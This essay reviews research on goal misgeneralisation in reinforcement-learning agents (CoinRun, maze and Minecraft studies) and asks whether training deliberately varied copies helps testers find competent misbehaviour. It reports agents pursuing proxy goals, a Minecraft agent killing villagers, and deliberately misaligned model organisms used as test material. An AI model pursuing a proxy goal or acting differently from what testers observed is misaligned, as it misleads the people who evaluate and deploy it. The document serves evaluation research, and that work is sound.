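A scenario search can find a fault in an agent, but it doesn't show whether the next training run would produce the same fault, because the reward may allow several outcomes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent gets stuck or acts senselessly when its surroundings change.

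Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that learned to go right would earn the same reward as one that learned to reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

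Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express the problem as

$$\pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in training},\qquad \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in the new environment}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^{R}$ is a policy that pursues the intended goal, and $\pi^{R'}$ is one that pursues another goal. The training levels give no way to tell the two goals apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

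The agent's behavior in CoinRun has more than two possible explanations. The coin always stood beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though they were trained together.

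The remedy was simple once the researchers knew about the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it.

### Recovering the goals that fit

Stuart Armstrong proposed that a learning algorithm should recover all the simple goals that fit its training data, not just the easiest one to learn. In CoinRun, these goals should include both reaching the coin and going right. The agent or a person could then choose between them.

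Armstrong and colleagues tried this with a program called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored, without reward, 50 levels where the coin had been moved. ACE compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The researchers describe how a person could pick the right goal by looking at one image for each, which takes a single bit of information. The agent then practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, with ACE's version of the chosen goal as its reward.

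| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a choice of goal | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did little better than random rightward movement, because many coins lie in the path of an agent moving right. ACE did clearly better than both, and in one example its agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had passed. But ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. The ordinary agent had no practice in the new levels, which may explain part of the gap. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it arrived at exactly these two goals.

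Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a similar method for classifying images and text, called DivDis. In their main illustration, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A program that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both get every training photograph right. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly, and each pair of heads has to give statistically independent answers on a second set of photographs without labels. Leaving out a term that keeps each head from always giving the same answer, the loss is

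$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j),$$

where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled photographs, and $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how well one head's answers predict the other's on the unlabelled ones.

| Unlabelled photograph | Animal head | Background head |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
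| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |

In this table, knowing the background head's answer doesn't help predict the animal head's, so their mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head could disagree as much as possible by giving the opposite of the animal head's answer on every unlabelled photograph, while still relying on the animal. Measuring mutual information would reveal this, because one head's answers would perfectly predict the other's.

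However, the result depends on the unlabelled photographs. If they show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal and background heads always give opposite answers. This maximises their mutual information, so the method penalises the two explanations it should find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested several such methods and found them very sensitive to the unlabelled data. Training more varied heads didn't solve the problem in practice.

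Lee and colleagues choose between heads by asking a person to label the examples on which the heads disagree most. In tasks where the training data fitted both explanations perfectly, four such labels gave better results than two other methods achieved with 128. A tester could similarly run varied copies of an agent and examine the scenarios where they behave most differently. This would miss any fault that all the copies share, because they would behave the same way.

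### Copies that differ only by chance

Before training copies to differ, a tester needs to know how much they already differ by chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured this in over 1,000 agents trained in small mazes. The study followed up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line or a yellow gem. The agent usually chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape.

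Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a simpler version of this task and changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the alternative was a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Agents with opposite preferences could be equally good at navigating the maze.

This was partly because of how computers represent colour. A yellow pixel combines a red signal and a green one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relied on green would go for the green line, while one that relied on red would go for the gem. During training, it made no difference which signal the agent used. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained about half of the variation in the original test.

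Some behaviours were rare. The researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of these agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The blog version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* also cites an earlier study of 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The copies' scores on a test of gender bias in occupations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7.

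A larger experiment used Minecraft. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) had found a fault in VPT, an OpenAI agent trained on 70,000 hours of video and then with reinforcement learning. VPT normally starts a game by chopping down a tree. The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and trapped it there with invisible barriers. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The researchers acknowledge that the scene was contrived. Without the barriers, VPT sometimes attacked, but the villager ran away and VPT gave up. The fault also looks more like mistaken perception than a mistaken goal, although a competent agent still did something nobody wanted.

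*MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces 140 copies of VPT, each further trained to follow instructions. Their training differed only in controlled sources of randomness. The copies were about equally capable on familiar tasks, but in one group, one agent killed villagers less than 5 per cent of the time and another nearly 50 per cent. A tester who watched the first agent for 20 episodes would have at least a 36 per cent chance of seeing no killing, and might conclude that the whole training method was safe.

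Very little randomness was enough to produce such variety. Some copies started with weights that differed by a single bit, the smallest possible change. They behaved almost as differently from one another as copies with different starting weights and differently ordered data.

This is compatible with Hedayatian and colleagues' finding that 32 independently trained robots walked in almost the same way, because they measured the robots on the training task, where the reward favours one good gait. The reward has no direct influence on what an agent does in situations it never met in training, so copies that look alike on familiar tasks can still behave very differently in new situations.

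### What repulsion could add to random seeds

None of these experiments trained the copies to differ, so the case for repulsion depends on the failures that varying only the random seed would miss. The Minecraft copies attack villagers at very different rates, but that is a single failure mode, and a tester would also want copies that fail in other ways.

Repulsion could help most when ordinary training runs all produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in CoinRun with several seeds, so training more agents would probably produce more that go right. Repulsion could also help find rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one training run out of 512, ten runs have a 2 per cent chance of producing it, and 512 runs would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. Each maze agent took about 40 minutes to train on a graphics processor. *STEVE-1* (2023), the source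 of the training method for the Minecraft copies, reports a computing cost of about $60, which makes 140 copies affordable, but nobody could train a leading language model hundreds of times to look for a rare fault.

However, a diversity reward measured in the training levels wouldn't separate the two goals in CoinRun, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that goes right behave identically there. The reward would instead encourage unnecessary jumps or detours. The copies need to earn the task reward in ordinary levels and the diversity reward in unfamiliar ones, much as DivDis trains its heads on labelled photographs and compares them on unlabelled ones.

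This creates two difficulties, the first being that the tester has to choose the unfamiliar levels. If these differ from the training levels only in the coin's position, the tester has already guessed the ambiguity and could test an ordinary agent on them. Repulsion is more useful if the levels vary in many ways at once, because the copies may then differ in a way that nobody thought to check.

The other difficulty is that a copy could earn the diversity reward by acting senselessly in unfamiliar levels, since it has no task to perform there. Requiring a minimum return in ordinary levels, as DOMiNO does, wouldn't prevent this. The tester needs evidence that the copy is still competently pursuing something. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check that scores agents on both the intended goal and a proxy goal, such as reaching a place where the reward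 used to be, in levels that distinguish the two. An agent that does badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy has misgeneralised, while one that does badly on both may just be confused. The check works only after someone has identified a likely proxy.

A fair experiment would train ten copies with repulsion and ten with different seeds, then test both groups in environments that the diversity reward did not use. The CoinRun, maze and Minecraft agents would all take little enough compute to make this practical. If the repelled copies showed more kinds of competent misbehaviour, a tester would have good reason to use repulsion.

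Varied copies could also help researchers test methods for detecting or correcting bad behaviour. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for stress tests on "as diverse a set of model organisms as possible". Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them, for example by using misleading training data or rewarding bad behaviour. The agenda also mentions "diversity games", but as a way to make a model's choices among equally good solutions harder to exploit.

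Artificial faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity even at the start of unrelated text, and that researchers could identify the subject from those changes with simple tools. Training models to differ from one another might also leave traces. A detection method might therefore succeed on a hundred varied model organisms by picking up traces of how researchers made them, then fail on a model that went wrong during ordinary training.

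### Possible failures and likely ones

A repelled copy that misbehaves shows that the reward permits the failure, but not how likely the failure is. If a copy earns full reward and then ignores a moved coin, the reward doesn't rule out ignoring the coin. A developer can object that ordinary training would never have produced such a copy, but a different seed, a larger network or a new training method might produce the same behaviour, even if the current agent is fine.

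This reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because every reward permits many failures. Suppose no training level has a purple background. A large enough network could collect every coin in training and still run into the nearest enemy whenever the background is purple. The same is true of almost any game, so the developer would learn nothing specific about CoinRun's reward from a copy that did this. A permitted failure is more interesting if an agent could reach it through something simple it learned in training, such as going right.

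Even a good training environment permits the wrong goal if the standard for success is loose. If coins are randomly placed in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that misses all of those coins loses only 2 per cent of its return. It would still pass a floor of 90 per cent of the full return, so repulsion could produce an agent that runs to the right wherever the coin is. Yet ordinary training on those levels usually taught agents to pursue the coin. The repelled copy would therefore show that the floor is low enough to permit the wrong goal, but it would be very weak evidence about what the developer's next agent will do.

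Removing the diversity reward and continuing ordinary training is a useful check for cooperative agents, but it helps less with goal misgeneralisation. If the intended goal and a wrong goal earn the same reward, further training gives the agent no incentive to switch. A copy trained to differ from the others may therefore keep the wrong goal, even if ordinary training would never have produced it.

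Predicting which goals ordinary training tends to produce would help more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained many of them to pursue a second object. They offered the finished agents 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

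Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences using only the sequence of training tasks. A tester could use these predictions to decide which failures of repelled copies to examine first. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence, so their results don't show how much the random seed could change the outcome. The maze and Minecraft experiments suggest that the seed could matter a lot. Predicting the goal that agents usually learn would also be a poor guide to the rare goals that some of them learn.

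The most direct check is to test the system that the developer plans to release in the scenario where the copy failed. If a repelled driving agent ignores red lights at night, the tester can run the ordinary agent at night. A failure shows that the ordinary agent has the same problem, while a success shows that this particular agent is safe in the scenes the tester tried. Running the same test on several ordinary copies gives some idea of the risk for the next training run. UK AISI raises a similar problem for language models, where a tester can push so hard that the result is an arbitrary jailbreak and not evidence of misalignment. It asks how researchers could measure when a test has become too adversarial.

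The likelihood matters more for some decisions than for others. A developer deciding whether to release a finished agent needs to know what that agent does, so a strange copy is useful mainly as a source of tests. A developer designing the next training run can act on less evidence. If moving a few coins would rule out a simple wrong goal, the change is worth making even if the developer doesn't know how many training runs would have learned that goal.
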